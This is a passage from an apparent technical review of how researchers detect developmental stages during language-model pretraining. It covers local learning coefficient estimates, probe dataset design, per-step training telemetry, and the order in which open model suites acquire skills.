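| 1,700 | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 | 1.12 | 0 of 48 |
| 1,700 | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 | 7.24 | 0 of 48 |
| Not stated | 10⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 1.41 | 48 of 48 |

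The rows with γ = 100 use the standard settings of a widely used software library. With the smaller step size, the loss fell below that of the checkpoint, because the gradient term trained the model on the 128 test strings while the noise randomly perturbed its weights. At least 21 of the 24 conditions gave negative LLC estimates, but a true LLC cannot be negative. This problem is probably worse on the bracket task than on ordinary text, because Pythia-1B is bad at the task and has a lot of room to improve.

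The first row comes from settings that Ji and colleagues used for a larger sweep over all 154 checkpoints. Its final loss of 10.56 is close to the 10.83 expected from guessing tokens at random. An LLC curve can look meaningful even when sampling has failed in this way. If every chain ends at roughly the same high loss, the estimate is close to *n*β times the difference between a constant and the checkpoint's own loss. The estimate then rises as the checkpoint's loss falls, whatever happens to its degeneracy. In the sweep, the full-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the ordinary loss, although the relationship was much weaker after step 2,000.

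Longer chains wouldn't have helped. In about 90% of the measurements on single components, the loss was still rising over the last 60 steps, so the chains had not settled, and with such weak localization they would only have moved further away. Ji and colleagues calculate that localization strong enough to hold the weights to within 5% of their typical size would take a γ of about 700,000. At that strength, the loss has almost no influence on where the samples go.

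Ji and colleagues didn't test the preconditioned sampler that Urdshals and colleagues used, so their result doesn't directly refute the compression study. But judging by its numbers, the compression study may have a similar problem. With *n*β = 30, an LLC estimate of 100 means that the samples' average loss was 100/30 = 3.3 nats above the checkpoint's. That is more than 30 times the limit Ji and colleagues set, and well above the 0.5-nat rise allowed in the compression tests.

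The estimates in that study therefore probably measure how badly fairly large disturbances damage the model. This would also explain why they correlate with tolerance to rounding, which is another large disturbance. They could still be useful for monitoring, but we can't use the volume law to interpret them. A developer using SGLD should at least record how far the weights move and how much the loss rises, and check that the LLC curve isn't just the loss curve upside down.

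### Does geometry follow what components do?

Ji and colleagues also measured the effects of small random changes close to the checkpoint, changing one component at a time. They did this for all 144 components of Pythia-1B (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks) at all 154 checkpoints. For comparison, they identified 26 components that do most of the bracket matching. Removing the information about open brackets from the relevant components cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random information of the same size had almost no effect.

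Close to the checkpoint, the LLC estimate measured almost entirely curvature. At the settings used for the final checkpoint, it ranked components in nearly the same order as the Fisher trace, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The Fisher trace, which can be computed without sampling chains, measures how quickly the model's predictions change, summed over all directions in which a component's weights can move.

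Raising *n*β relative to γ should turn the estimate into a count of constrained directions, which levels off at the true LLC in a simple model. In Pythia-1B, the part of the estimate that comes from curvature never levelled off. It roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase in *n*β/γ, and later grew even faster. Constrained and free directions were not clearly separated, so the count depended on the cutoff chosen between them.

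The main positive result is that changes in a component's Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect, after allowing for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. Ji and colleagues measured the causal effect by setting the component's output to zero and recording how much the model's predictions changed. The correlation is for the Fisher trace, not for an LLC estimated by sampling.

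Most of that correlation reflects a trend across the whole model. Ji and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.50 when they compared each component's Fisher trace with the median causal effect of all components, and 0.26 when they used the causal effect of another component chosen at random. The Fisher trace may therefore show that the model is changing, but it is a poor guide to which part is responsible. A component's trace can also change because other parts of the model change. When the team swapped weights between checkpoints, the component's own weights accounted for only about a fifth of the change in its trace.

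The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component. Changes in the count correlated at 0.40 with changes in that component's own causal effect and at 0.13 with the model-wide median. For the 26 components of the bracket circuit, however, the correlation with their own effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component can become more influential along directions the data already constrain, without adding to the count. This low correlation is a serious weakness for watching a known mechanism develop.

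Measuring components one at a time can also miss shared roles. Suppose a model's output is *a* + *b* − *ab*, and both *a* and *b* are 1. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. The eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer behaved somewhat like this, since removing them together did far more damage than the sum of the separate removals. Changes in their combined Fisher trace followed the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing them all (0.03).

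Even though the samples had moved so far, the SGLD estimates from the larger sweep correlated at 0.46 with how well a linear probe could read the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket from the model's internal state. None of the measurements close to the checkpoint tracked this ability. But changes in the estimates and in probe performance from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.02, so the estimates shared a long-term trend with the ability and couldn't show when it developed.

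The agreement also depends on the text. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate and the causal effect ranked the 144 components similarly on artificial bracket strings (correlation 0.64), but much less so on brackets in natural text (0.16). The natural sample was small, with 177 closing brackets against 5,493 in the artificial strings, and Ji and colleagues had not checked that the same circuit handles both. For these results, they scaled the random changes to the typical size of each set of weights. When they used changes of the same absolute size for every weight, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.56. The correlation was lower on natural text with both methods, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how the researchers disturb the weights.

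## Which text should the statistics be computed on?

Every statistic that involves running the model depends on the text the model runs on. This includes curvature and the LLC, because researchers compute both from the loss on that text.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* compared LLC estimates for individual heads of the 3-million-parameter language model on two kinds of text. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same value on the training mixture, but one had a clearly higher value than the other on code from GitHub. The weights were the same in both measurements, so this discrepancy came only from the choice of text. Removing each head in turn showed that the one with the higher value on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

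Some statistics need only the weights, such as the size of a weight matrix, its effective rank or the distance between two checkpoints. They take little compute, and a badly chosen probe dataset can't distort them. But they can't distinguish changes that affect the model's predictions from changes that don't, such as a move along the free direction in the earlier (*u* + *v*)² example. They also reveal little about what the model has learned. The output layer is a partial exception because each token has its own weights there, which let He and colleagues link fading patterns to groups of tokens.

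### How a rare skill disappears from the average

Suppose a model learns to close blocks correctly in one programming language. The language makes up 1% of the training mixture, and the skill affects 10% of that language's tokens, or 0.1% of all tokens. The loss on those tokens falls by 2 nats.

| Text used for the average | Share of tokens affected | Fall in average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mixture | 0.1% | 0.002 |
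| Only that programming language | 10% | 0.2 |
| Only the affected tokens | 100% | 2 |

The improvement lowers the average loss on the whole mixture by only 0.002 nats, so a rise of 0.002 nats on all the other tokens would cancel it. A larger sample makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make the improvement bigger or stop the model's loss from fluctuating between checkpoints.

The average loss mostly reflects common tokens. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia et al., 2023) found that 5% of vocabulary entries accounted for about half of a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model's total loss. The model predicts these tokens fairly well, but they occur so often that their losses add up.

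### Four kinds of probe dataset

A sample of the training mixture is best for finding changes that affect most of the model. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar sample of 15,000 sequences of general web text, each up to 512 tokens long. It computes the effective rank of the final layer's last-token representations across all the sequences. In Pythia and OLMo 2, the effective rank fell quickly, then rose, then fell again, while the loss declined almost steadily. The same pattern appeared with different numbers of sequences, sequence lengths, datasets and layers, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one web collection, although these checks don't cover multilingual models.

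The sample has to grow with the model, because effective rank can't exceed the number of vectors used to compute it. The team gives a minimum of about 10,000 sequences. Their largest model, Pythia-12B, has 5,120 numbers in each vector, whereas the reference model might have about 29,000. Keeping the same ratio would take about 85,000 sequences, or up to 44 million tokens. Running the model on that much text takes less computation than one training step.

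Computing statistics separately for each domain reveals changes that a general average dilutes. Magnusson and colleagues collected text from 546 domains, including 100 programming languages and 100 Reddit forums, with about 100,000 tokens for most domains. One pass over all of it processes about 62 million tokens, roughly as many as one training step of the reference run. They also trained six 1-billion-parameter models, each on a different collection of text. The three trained only on web pages did very badly on a few domains, and sometimes got worse on them during training.

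Domain labels can mislead, however. One of these models had a loss of 12.9 nats on scientific papers from one collection, which is worse than guessing at random, and 2.6 nats on academic papers from another. The collections overlap in subject, but the first contains a lot of LaTeX, the code that scientists use to typeset formulas, so the loss reflected formatting much more than knowledge of science. Magnusson and colleagues report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the two figures become 391,171 and 14. An average of perplexities over domains would depend almost entirely on the first, so it is safer to average the losses.

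Minimal pairs test one narrow skill with very little text. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used 3,577 BLiMP items on subject-verb agreement, such as "The octopi have" against "The octopi has". That is under 40,000 tokens, at around ten per item. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training and stayed there. A smaller step within that period suggests that the model learned to handle irregular plurals before sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb.

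Accuracy on minimal pairs becomes uninformative once the model gets nearly all of them right. OLMo-1B's accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but its internal activity on the same sentences kept changing until the end of the run at 3 trillion. Measuring an internal statistic on those sentences as well would show such changes and take almost no extra compute.

Researchers can control exactly what a synthetic task requires of the model. Liu and colleagues built some of their 91 tasks by combining simpler ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires forming "running" and writing it in capitals. If a model fails a combined task, researchers can check which part it can't do. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used an even simpler task to find induction heads. As in the earlier copying test, they repeated a random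 sequence, which the model can't have memorised. Each copy had 50 tokens. At each token in the second copy, they measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed it in the first copy.

A synthetic task may not reflect how the model handles ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, the LLC estimate agreed much less well with components' causal effects on natural brackets than on artificial ones. Many synthetic tasks are also too small. Liu and colleagues' tasks have between 5 and 1,000 items, and several have only 20. On 20 items, a model with a true accuracy of 75% has a 41% chance of scoring 80% or more, so it can easily cross an 80% threshold too early. With 1,000 items, the chance is practically zero, and even at 100 tokens each, those items would total only 100,000 tokens.

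The definition of success also affects how similar the order of skills looks across models. When Liu and colleagues dated each skill by when a model first reached 50% accuracy, the order had an average correlation of 0.86 between models. When they set the threshold at half of each model's own best score, the correlation fell to 0.53. A weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task.

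### Text the model has already seen

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured finished models' loss on their own training batches, in the order of training. The batches were random samples of the same mixture, so any systematic difference in loss had to come from when the model trained on them. Loss on early batches was about the same as on unseen text. Loss on later batches was lower, but the batches with the lowest loss often came some way before the end of training.

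The timing depended mainly on the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The final weights are roughly an average of the updates from about the last 1/(learning rate × weight decay) steps. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, this is 100,000 steps, or a tenth of the reference run.

If researchers built a probe dataset from documents that the reference run trains on around step 300,000, the loss on them would probably dip around then and climb back over the next few hundred thousand steps. On a plot, that would look like a developmental stage. The effect got smaller as Bergsma and colleagues increased the number of training tokens per parameter from 20 to 1,280. The reference run uses only 20, so it would probably be affected more than models trained on more tokens per parameter.

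The solution is to set text aside before training and remove copies of it from the training data. Magnusson and colleagues removed every training document that shared a paragraph with their test text, ignoring very short paragraphs. They skipped this check for code because its lines are short and often repeated. A developer would need another method for code, such as holding out whole software projects and searching the training data for copies of their files.

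### Changes in the mixture and differences between tokenizers

Many developers add more mathematics, code or instructions near the end of pretraining. If the probe dataset follows the current mixture, the model's average loss on it will jump when the mixture changes, even if the model is the same. A fixed probe dataset avoids this, but the loss curves can still bend because the model is learning from different text. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model ten times, each time placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. The final loss on code-rich text depended on the placement.

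A developer should mark every change of data mixture on the plots and, if possible, score a sample of the later mixture from the beginning of the run. If the trend in mathematics loss changes just as the share of mathematics in the data rises, the new data is the most likely cause, though the model may also have entered a new stage. This is partly why OLMo 2's jump on school mathematics problems during mid-training is hard to interpret.

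Tokenizers matter mainly when researchers compare different models. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text. The first splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 nats, for a total of 500. The second splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4 nats, for a total of 480. The second model has the higher loss per token but predicts the passage better. Dividing the total by the number of bytes and converting to bits gives 0.72 bits per byte for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Magnusson and colleagues consider bits per byte only a partial solution and prefer to give all models the same vocabulary, which isn't possible with models that others have already trained.

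The tokenizer can also change which items are in a test. Bayazit and colleagues kept only sentence pairs in which the right and wrong answers differ in a single token. Whether a pair qualifies depends on how the tokenizer splits the verb, so models with different tokenizers may be tested on slightly different pairs.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

A task gives little information when the model fails or passes nearly every item. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, describe this with a standard model from educational testing. The probability of a correct answer is

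*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the language model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. The information the item gives about ability is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*). With *a* = 1, this is 0.25 for an item the model gets right half the time, but only 0.01 for one it gets right 99% of the time, so it would take about 25 of the easy items to learn as much.

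Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each item from the results of 102 other models, then chose the most informative items for each checkpoint of six training runs of models with up to 65 billion parameters. With ten items per benchmark, the scores' total up-and-down movement was about 11 times their net change over the run, compared with 28 times for an earlier method that used ten fixed items. This makes the curves much easier to read. But the difficulty estimates come from finished models, and different items may be hard for a half-trained model. Choosing items separately for each checkpoint also means that the text changes between checkpoints, which would distort internal statistics such as effective rank. For stage detection, it seems better to score every checkpoint on the same wide range of items and decide later how to weight them.

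For hard tasks, a continuous score can show progress before the model gets anything right. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) replaced accuracy with the number of bits per byte the model needs to predict the correct answer. They divided the spread of scores between models of the same size by the fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints. For models with 1 billion parameters, switching to bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on school mathematics problems and from 2.0 to 41.8 on a set of short programming tasks. The same fluctuation obscures developmental stages, though the ratio doesn't directly measure how well a test detects them. A model can also improve its bits per byte by getting better at predicting the style of an answer, without getting any closer to solving the problem.

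Using more test items doesn't always help. Heineman and colleagues got a better signal-to-noise ratio from 16 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, than from the whole exam. Other researchers had found a lot of wrong answer keys in many of the noisiest subjects.

### Probes chosen after seeing the result

With enough curves, some will appear to turn by chance. If each of 100 curves has a 5% chance of a false turn somewhere in the run, about five will have one, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. A researcher who then selects the tasks whose curves turned can easily end up with a convincing stage that is only noise.

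Aoyama and Wilcox show how much a result can depend on the choice of data. They studied why language models' predictions match human reading times best fairly early in training and less well later. On three of their four sets of reading data, the best match came at about the time specialised attention heads formed. They then removed heads one at a time from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. On one set of reading data, removing the heads most involved in induction improved the match most, which seemed to explain the decline. That explanation doesn't hold in general, because other models, checkpoints and reading data gave mixed results, and in small GPT-2 models the relationship was mostly reversed.

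### A workable design

The following sizes would suit the reference run. They are rough estimates based on the studies above.

| Part | Contents | Tokens | When to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sample of the mixture | 200 domains with 100,000 tokens each | 20M | Every checkpoint |
| Panel of targeted tasks | 50 tasks with 1,000 items each, from very easy to very hard | About 5M | Every checkpoint |
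| Reserve set | A second held-out sample, new items for each task and different tests of the same skills | At least 25M | Only around a suspected boundary |

One pass gives both the separate domain losses and the ordinary average loss, which is the mean of the domain losses weighted by each domain's share of the original mixture. Scoring the first two parts every 1,000 steps would add about 0.04% to the training computation. A developer can also log domain losses on the training batches, but those batches change from step to step, so they don't replace a fixed sample.

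The LLC has to be estimated separately for each kind of text. Running the shorter sampling protocol on ten domains at every checkpoint would add about 1.3%, so it makes sense to start with the whole mixture and add a domain only where its loss curve has bent.

The developer should fix all three parts before training starts and keep the reserve set out of the routine plots. When results on the panel suggest a boundary, researchers should write down which curve they expect to turn, in which direction and between which checkpoints, before they score the reserve. If the curve for the new items from the same task doesn't turn, the boundary was probably noise. If it does but the curves for the different tests of the skill don't, the change may be specific to one format, since tests of generalization that look similar often give different results. Once researchers have seen the results on the reserve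 items, they can't use those items to independently check a second boundary in the same curve, so the developer should divide the reserve into several subsets in advance.

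## What can be measured while the run is still going?

The reference run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, but every step produces measurements, called telemetry, that a developer can log with almost no extra compute. Engineers collect most of it to catch a run that is about to fail and waste compute. There is much less evidence that telemetry shows when a model enters a new developmental stage.

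### What a training step already produces

In each step, the software computes the activations (the numbers each layer passes on to the next), a loss for every token, a gradient for every weight, and then the new weights. To log these, it reduces them to a few numbers. For example, to get the size of a layer's gradient, each machine adds up the squares of the entries it holds, the machines add their totals, and the software takes the square root. On the reference run, doing this for the whole gradient takes about 2 trillion operations, compared with 120 million trillion for the step itself.

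The table assumes 100 layers, each with six weight matrices and 230 attention heads, and four-byte numbers logged at every step. The last row is for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks (experts) and a small router picks a few of them for each token. It assumes 384 experts per layer, as in the 314-billion-parameter model described in the technical report *Motif 3* (2026).

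| Measurement | Extra work | Numbers per step | Log for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | None | 1 | 4 MB |
| Loss in each of 200 domains | One addition per token | 400 | 1.6 GB |
| Size of the weights, gradient and update for each matrix | One pass over the weights | 1,800 | 7 GB |
| Typical and largest activation at two points in each layer | One pass over those activations | 400 | 1.6 GB |
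| Largest attention score in each head | Very little, with modified software | 23,000 | 92 GB |
| Number of tokens sent to each expert | Counting | 38,400 | 154 GB |

The complete log would take up about 260 GB, an eighth of the size of one weights-only checkpoint. At each step the machines would have to combine about 260 KB of measurements, far less than the 2 TB in a full set of gradients at two bytes per value. Reading numbers off a GPU mid-step can hold up the computation, so it helps to collect them in one list and send them together.

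These measurements require no extra forward passes because they are computed from the batch the model is already training on. Measuring critical sharpness takes several extra passes, and scoring a fixed probe dataset takes one. Scoring the 25-million-token dataset suggested in the previous section every 100 steps would add about 0.4% to the training computation. This would show when changes happen ten times more precisely than the checkpoints can, and the developer would only have to store the scores.

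### Loss by domain

A developer can split the training loss by domain in four steps:

1. The data loader labels every token with the source of its document.
2. After the forward pass, each GPU adds up the losses for each label and counts the tokens.
3. The machines add their sums and counts together.
4. The software divides each total loss by its count and logs the result.

Each token needs its own domain label because one training sequence often contains many documents. *Motif 3* gives an example of a 256,000-token sequence that contains 473 documents. To compute a domain's average loss across machines, the total loss from all machines should be divided by the total number of tokens. If one machine has 10 tokens from a domain with an average loss of 3 and another has 990 with an average loss of 2, the correct average is 2.01, but averaging the two averages gives 2.5.

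Some training software makes the second step harder. Motif 3 has a vocabulary of about 220,000 tokens, and storing a score for every possible next token would take over 13 GB for each portion of the batch that a GPU processes at once. Its developers therefore use a program that computes the loss in chunks and returns only the total. To get domain losses, they would have to change the program to return the loss on each token. Those losses would take up only 80 MB for a 20-million-token batch.

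The larger difficulty is noise. A domain that makes up 1% of the reference run's batch supplies 200,000 tokens per step. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error of their average is 3/√200,000, or about 0.007 nats. That assumes the tokens are independent, but tokens from one document tend to be easy or hard together. With *m* tokens per document and a correlation of ρ between their losses, the standard error grows by a factor of

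√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

For documents of 1,000 tokens and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 4.6. The 200,000 tokens are equivalent to about 9,500 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.031 nats. The 0.02 is a guess, so a developer should measure the real noise from the step-to-step variation in the log.

Averaging over *k* steps divides the standard error by √*k*, but it also spreads any sudden change over *k* steps.

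| Steps averaged | Standard error, independent tokens | Standard error, correlated tokens | Training covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0067 | 0.031 | 20M tokens |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0097 | 200M tokens |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.0031 | 2B tokens |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 20B tokens |

The programming skill in the earlier example lowers the loss by 0.2 nats in a domain with 1% of the tokens. If the drop were sudden, the domain's loss would fall by more than four standard errors from one step to the next. The loss on the whole mixture would fall by only 0.002 nats, and detecting that with the same confidence would take about 75 steps on either side of the drop, assuming nothing else moved the loss in the meantime. The number of steps rises with the square of the precision required, so a change a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many steps to detect.

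Long averages are a particular problem early in training. If the reorganisation that He and colleagues found in Pythia's output layer occurred at the same token counts on the reference run, it would last from about step 54 to step 170, and a 100-step average would blur most of it. A fixed probe dataset is better for detecting small changes because every reading uses the same text, so much of the sampling error cancels out between readings.

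A developer could also save the loss on every token. At two bytes each, the losses for the whole run would take up 40 TB, as much as the weights from 20 checkpoints. Researchers could later group the tokens by categories they hadn't chosen in advance, such as closing brackets in one programming language.

### Attention scores and expert load

An attention head gives every earlier token a score, or logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into shares of attention. If the scores get very large, almost all the attention goes to one token and training can become unstable. This is a known problem with Muon, an optimizer that many developers now use instead of Adam for large weight matrices.

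The Chinese lab Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with a method that measures the largest attention score in each head. When a score exceeds a threshold, the method shrinks the weights that produce it. For example, if the largest score is 250 and the threshold is 100, the method scales that head's scores by 0.4. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

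Fast attention programs never store the full table of scores, so logging the maximum means either changing the program or computing the scores again. Huang and colleagues call both options unacceptable in a large run, but Motif 3's developers changed their program with negligible added work. It already kept a running maximum for each row of scores, and they modified it to output the largest of these for each head. They check and clip every 10 steps, with a threshold of 100 in the main phase and 200 for very long texts.

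The threshold of 100 doesn't carry over to every model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works normally. Between 26 and 28 of its heads were above 100, and the overall maximum stayed within 1% of its starting value during fine-tuning. A rising score is probably a better warning than a high one. If scores are clipped at 100, a logged curve that levels off there may only have reached the threshold.

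Expert load is easier to log because the software already has to count each expert's tokens before sending them. In *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer of a large test model received 2.2 to 2.7 times an even share of the tokens under Muon, and 1.07 times under AdamW, a common version of Adam. Imbalance like this wastes capacity, and the loss can be slow to reflect it. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), one small model used the equivalent of only 28 experts in its ninth layer and reached a best training loss of 4.16, while a version with an extra balancing term used 474 and reached 4.12.

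The router can have a problem even when the load is perfectly balanced. In a layer with two experts, for example, it might send half the tokens entirely to one and half entirely to the other, so that it no longer mixes the experts for any token. Huang and colleagues therefore log the entropy of the router's probabilities for each token, which is zero in this example and highest when the router gives all experts equal probability. The usual level in working models varies from 49% of the maximum in a DeepSeek model to 94% in one from OpenAI, so a single reading is hard to interpret here too.

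### Faults that the loss hides

Telemetry has repeatedly revealed faults before they affected the loss. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the activations of one or two experts per layer grew rapidly while the other experts behaved normally and the training loss hardly moved. The developers now monitor the ratio of the largest expert's activation size to the median for its layer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a case where the loss on an auxiliary task, predicting tokens further ahead, began to spike before the main training loss did.

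Huang and colleagues tested early warning more directly by creating a fault themselves. They trained models with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token, and rounded some of the numbers used to compute attention gradients. They then measured how the attention weights had changed over the previous 500 steps. By step 15,000 of the run with the heaviest rounding, these changes had become concentrated in fewer directions, and their stable rank, a measure related to effective rank, was 51% of its value in a healthy run. The stable rank of the weights themselves was still 96% of its healthy value. The loss did not begin to rise until about step 19,000, some 4,000 steps after the fault was visible in the weight changes.

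On the reference run, keeping an old copy of the weights that produce attention scores would take roughly 0.7 TB, which is manageable. Interpreting the changes in those weights is harder, because changes in a healthy model can also be concentrated in a few directions. Huang and colleagues recognised the fault by comparing the faulty run with a healthy run of the same model, but a frontier developer has no second trillion-parameter run. A smaller model trained on the same recipe might serve as the comparison, but nobody knows how closely its curve would match that of a healthy full-size run.

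### Can telemetry mark a developmental stage?

The best candidate is the loss on the 500th token of a passage relative to the loss on the 50th, which researchers have already measured on checkpoints. It fell as the induction circuit formed in the 3-million-parameter model. A developer can make the same comparison from the training batch by labelling tokens with their position in the document. With sequences of about 4,000 tokens, a band of 100 positions around each point would supply up to half a million tokens per step. The public Pythia checkpoints show only that copying arrived between steps 512 and 1,000, whereas logging this comparison at every step might have dated it to within a few steps.

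Other changes in the curves are harder to interpret. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the activations in the early layers began to grow at around 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at around 11 trillion. In two smaller models from the same family, they had risen, fallen and then settled. The developers saw this as a sign that information was passing poorly between layers. The change was easy to date, but it doesn't seem to correspond to anything the model learned.

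Training settings can create similar bends. In Huang and colleagues' runs, router entropy often fell during the first 1,000 steps and then recovered, which could look like a developmental stage on a plot. How far it fell depended on the learning rate, and whether it recovered depended partly on the batch size. At a learning rate of 0.01, it recovered with batches of 384 but ended much lower with batches of 24 or 96.

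Some evidence suggests that weight changes contain information missing from the loss. Wang and colleagues studied how predictable Pythia's weight changes are and found that different types of weights changed their behaviour at different times. No single event in the loss curve accounted for these shifts. In Pythia-70M, for example, the weights in the large matrices began to reverse direction more often than expected by chance. The team used saved checkpoints, but a developer could compute the same statistics during training by keeping a few recent copies of the weights. Wang and colleagues note where the shifts coincide with known developments in Pythia but don't claim that one explains the other.

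No one seems to have tested directly which of these measurements detect stage boundaries. The 3-million-parameter model is quick to train, and researchers already know its first four stages. Someone could log every measurement in the table during a new run and see which curves turn at the known boundaries, then repeat the run with a different learning rate to see which turns move.

Some questions would still require a saved checkpoint. If one expert handles program code, another handles French, and they gradually swap roles, the load on each could stay the same. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) addresses this by running the same text through successive checkpoints and counting how many tokens still go mainly to the same expert. It also removes experts one at a time and measures how much the loss rises. A developer could pause the run and do either test on the live model, but investigating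 a bend that someone notices in the log a month later would require the old weights.

### What frontier developers have published

Frontier developers rarely publish loss measurements, let alone other telemetry. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released a partial record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), measured here on a fixed held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards.

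*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that METR should have treated this as the default explanation, but does not claim that it is definitely true.

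The exact slopes are uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, that the chart may not correct for this, and that OpenAI says the held-out sample is small. If the sample had 200,000 tokens, the standard error calculated above would be 0.031 nats, more than a year's progress on the earlier trend. Since every model was scored on the same text, much of that error would cancel in comparisons between them. The later fall is also probably too large for sampling error alone to explain.

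Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not cover reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so most of the progress between them must have come after pretraining.

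Neither developer's curve can reveal a developmental stage. OpenAI's curve has one point per model, so the bend in February 2026 is a change from one model to the next and doesn't show what happened during any run. OpenAI must have logged the loss throughout each run, but it hasn't released those logs.

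## What have open checkpoints shown about the order in which models learn?

Frontier developers don't release checkpoints from their runs, so nearly all public evidence about the order in which language models learn comes from open model suites. Models from different families go through similar changes in a similar order. Estimates of when those changes happen are less reliable, especially in the first 1% or so of training, when the layer that produces the predictions is changing quickly.

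### From word frequency to longer phrases

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested how much of a model's behaviour three simple rules can explain. Suppose a sentence begins "He poured a cup of". A rule based only on word frequency favours "the", because it is so common. A 5-gram rule, which looks up what usually follows those last four words in the training data, favours "coffee" or "tea". The third rule favours words similar in meaning to the words before them. For each checkpoint, the team fitted

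log *P*(word) ≈ *a* + *b*₁ × log frequency + *b*₂ × log 5-gram probability + *b*₃ × similarity

and calculated R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that this formula explains.

They studied 1,418 checkpoints from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-2, and 18 small models they trained themselves. They tested them on about 117,000 words in sentences that none of the models had seen. In every model, the weight on frequency rose first, then fell while the weight on 5-grams rose, and after that both changed slowly. They also compared the models' predictions with n-grams of one to five words, and the match peaked later for longer n-grams. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024) had found the same order in five small GPT-2 models. This order also fits the bigram and n-gram stages of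 the 3-million-parameter model.

The three rules explain the most variation when the weight on frequency peaks, with an R² between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the model. At that point, a model has learned little beyond which words are common. R² then falls sharply, most of all in the largest models, though it stays above 0.5. The largest Pythia models begin to beat the smaller ones on standard benchmarks during this decline, so the rules probably don't explain the abilities that developers care about.

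The timing of the phases varied much more than their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later than the smaller. The GPT-2 models and the team's own models trained on a quarter as many tokens per step as Pythia, yet they generally reached each phase in fewer steps. They therefore needed less than a quarter as many tokens, so it is risky to use Pythia's token counts to estimate when these phases occur in the reference run.

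### The order of skills

Liu and colleagues compared ten models from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families, dating each skill by the first checkpoint with more than 80% accuracy. The models learned copying first, then simple operations on letters, such as changing case, then translation and facts such as capital cities, and finally multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning. The rank correlation between two models' orders (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

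Model size seems to matter about as much as model family:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
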